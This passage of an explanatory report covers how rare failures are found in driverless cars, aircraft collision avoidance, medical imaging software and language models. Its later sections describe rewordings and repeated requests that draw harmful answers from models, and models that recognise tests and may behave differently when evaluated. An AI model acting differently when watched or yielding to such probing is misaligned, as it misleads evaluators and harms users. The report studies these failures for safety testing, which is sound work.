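Field monitoring can find hazards that the developer missed, especially if it records near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission tested several possible indicators of danger on American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored each indicator by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

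The results are useful, but even an indicator with a score of 0.883 could produce mostly false alarms, and the gap to the vehicle ahead does not measure the risk to a child beside the road. If the software never detects the child, its log may not record a near miss. Companies therefore need some information from outside the car's software, such as complaints, citations, school bus camera footage and human review of randomly sampled video.

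### Independent testing before release

The best reason for independent testing is that the developer otherwise chooses the scenarios, runs the tests and decides which results matter, while losing money for every month of delay. An outside tester can test every company's cars on the same scenarios, keep some of them secret, and reject simulated results that it cannot reproduce on a track. Cars that drive into flood water or past stopped school buses endanger people who never agreed to take part in a trial, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to check them first.

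The main argument against it is that a practical test, like the track tests of automatic braking, would have too few runs to establish safety. The company may also replace the software a few weeks later, and outsiders may know too little about the system to choose its most likely triggering conditions. A pass could give the public false confidence, while a long approval process could delay a car that is safer than the drivers it would replace. For the invented fleet in the injury table, delaying 100 million miles of driving would mean 48 more serious injuries overall.

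These objections are strong against a single examination that claims to certify a car as safe, but much weaker against independent tests that check the developer's own evidence. Suppose a company submits 10,000 simulated results and 5% of them are wrong. A tester who repeats 60 of them at random on a track has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and can then demand an explanation before the cars carry passengers. The tester would still have to add new scenarios, because rechecking the company's results cannot reveal a situation that the company never simulated.

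## The same methods applied to other AI systems

Engineers use many of the same methods to look for rare failures in software that keeps aircraft apart, reads X-rays or answers questions. These methods work best when a few numbers fully describe each situation and anyone can tell when the system has failed. Aircraft collision avoidance meets these conditions best, and general-purpose language models meet them least.

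### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or stay level, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the ACAS X family to replace the older system, TCAS, and an American aviation standards body accepted ACAS X in 2018.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tests prototypes of ACAS X with the same search for likely failures that researchers later applied to cars. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew before they received an instruction. The pilots then obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A run counted as a near-collision if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

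The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not failure rates. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

Many of the near-collisions required very unusual flying, such as a pilot suddenly climbing hard towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. ACAS X could prevent some of these by warning earlier, but it would also give more needless warnings. A more important failure involved three aircraft. Each pair exchanges messages to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Here, this happened to all three at once, and they received the same instruction and kept converging at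 similar heights. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and, in a second search, 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X is safer overall, with a near-collision rate 17% lower than with TCAS in 75 million simulated encounters. But it sometimes warns later than TCAS to avoid needless warnings, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Car developers could search each software update in the same way for faults like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release.

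This search was easier than a similar one for cars because an encounter between aircraft is much simpler to describe. The simulator represented each aircraft with seven numbers: its speed, three coordinates and three angles. ACAS X measures the distance, direction and height of other aircraft from their radio signals, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. It gives only about ten types of instruction, all about vertical movement. Even so, the adversary could make up to three choices per second for each pilot, or 300 in a 50-second encounter between two aircraft, so nobody could try every combination.

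The probabilities were also better founded than those in road testing, because the two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on radar recordings of the whole American airspace. Road testers have no comparable record of how children move between parked vehicles. The three-aircraft encounters were less realistic, since they all began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre.

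Developers used flight tests as well as simulation. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that they flew scripted encounters in controlled airspace, partly to check their simulations. They then flew ACAS Xa, the version that directly replaces TCAS, across the United States for nine months.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Developers of software that reads X-rays have plenty of real cases to test it on, and an X-ray doesn't react to the software as a pedestrian reacts to a car. They can therefore rerun every old case on each new version. But good average accuracy can hide failures on a rare kind of patient or scan, just as a low total of pedestrian injuries can hide a fault that affects children in the dark.

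Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied software that detects a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air outside the lung. They scored how well it ranked X-rays with the condition above those without it, on the same scale as the danger indicators for driving, where guessing scores 0.5. The software scored 0.87 overall. It scored 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, but only 0.77 for those without one.

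About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain, and the software had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. The software was worst at finding untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the cases the software had missed and noticing how many had no drain. This resembles a crash investigation, and it works only if the reviewer recognises the pattern. Testers can also label subgroups in advance, much as road testers list scenarios. When the researchers did this for hip fractures, the software detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the true miss rate for them could be from about 3% to 25%.

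A third method uses a program to group similar images. In the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors but only 17% of those in a group with many errors, so a person comparing the groups would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The method did not separate the subgroups usefully in a collection of bone X-rays.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example. In a subgroup of men with a high body mass index, a model was 89% accurate but detected only 10% of the patients who had the condition. Its accuracy could still be high because few of the men were ill. The model correctly cleared 95% of the healthy men, which implies that about 7% of the subgroup had the condition. Classifying every man as healthy would therefore have been about 93% accurate.

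A lower detection threshold might find more of these patients, since the model still ranked ill men above healthy ones 77% of the time. As with pedestrian detectors, it would also cause more false alarms.

Testers can compare such groups only if somebody has recorded the relevant trait. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records may omit differences in how a scanner produced an image. Automatic grouping may also miss these differences, because it usually relies on the model's internal description of each image, and training encourages the model to ignore them.

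### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse the same request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and received each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

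Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to address this gap by measuring how close each test request comes to causing a failure, using the probability p that it produces the harmful answer. Like the distance in a near miss, p is informative even when no failure occurs.

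The researchers convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a and b are constants estimated from the ten scores. To forecast the worst score among n requests, they extend the line to the score at which S equals 1/n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, though not all.

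For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The results of a 1,000-request test might therefore include no harmful answers and still support a forecast that somebody will find a request that produces one within a few dozen attempts.

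Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% of forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

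Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes far more computation. A smaller test with complete answers also gave good forecasts. But the largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of requests, so nobody has checked the method on billions.

### When the test requests are unlike the real ones

The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and include the kinds that cause the worst failures. It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the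 error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They explain that a forecast can fail badly when a rare kind of request is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the requests. A test of 44 requests has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a test of 891 almost always contains at least one. A better formula cannot solve this if the answers to common requests reveal little about the answers to rare ones. The same problem arises when a car's perception software fails only for a child in a particular costume.

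Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. Without safeguards, the highest probability that one model would reveal a secret password rose from 11% to over 50%.

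A small change in the wording of a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate very small probabilities, altering each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

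They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question appeared in both parts.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes doing this for GPT-5.4. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. However, recorded users can't react to the new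 model's answers, and old conversations don't include uses that people discover only after release.

### What makes cars easier to test

Five conditions make it easier to test a driverless car than a general-purpose language model:

| Condition | Driverless car | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded ODD | specified roads, speeds and weather | no real equivalent |
| Countable exposure | miles driven | requests or tasks, which vary much more than miles |
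| Human benchmark | crash rates of drivers in the same area | for some tasks only |
| Visible harm | usually obvious at once | often delayed or hidden |
| Compulsory crash reports | required by federal order | required in some places, for certain serious incidents |

A company can give a language model something like an ODD by selling it only for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about train tickets. But while a car company can use a map to keep its cars off certain streets, customers can type anything into a ticket chatbot, so the software has to detect requests that are outside its limits, and it may miss some.

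Companies can count requests easily, and a popular model receives them much faster than a fleet covers miles. At a billion requests a day, a failure that happens once in 100 million requests would happen ten times a day. The failure rate per request is hard to interpret, though, because one request may be for a recipe and another may start hours of work on a company's computers. Outside researchers also rarely see the conversations, which are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether publicly available conversations could be used instead.

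Researchers can compare software with doctors on a specific task, such as finding fractures. But there are no official records of how often people give harmful advice in general, so a developer cannot calculate an overall human rate to beat. A human average would also be a poor standard for requests to help build a weapon, since one harmful answer could matter more than thousands of correct refusals.

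Police, insurers and passengers can see the damage from a collision, but a chatbot's bad medical advice may hurt somebody weeks later without anyone making the connection, and a person who obtains dangerous instructions has a reason to hide it. Developers therefore often use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. When harmful answers are very rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases, as with software that predicts dangerous moments on the road.

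The European Union and California require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents. These rules cover much less than the crash reporting order for automated vehicles, and they depend on someone noticing the harm.

### Users who seek failures and models that recognise tests

Some users of language models deliberately look for requests that produce harmful answers, whereas few pedestrians try to make a car hit them. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a user who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Users can also change the wording after each refusal and share what works, so a rare kind of request can become common within days. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt in this way, and a forecast of harmful answers based on last month's requests could be much too low.

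A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Such remarks do not prove that a result is wrong, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which they had little effect on behaviour. More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In OpenAI's study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as they mislabelled real conversations as tests.
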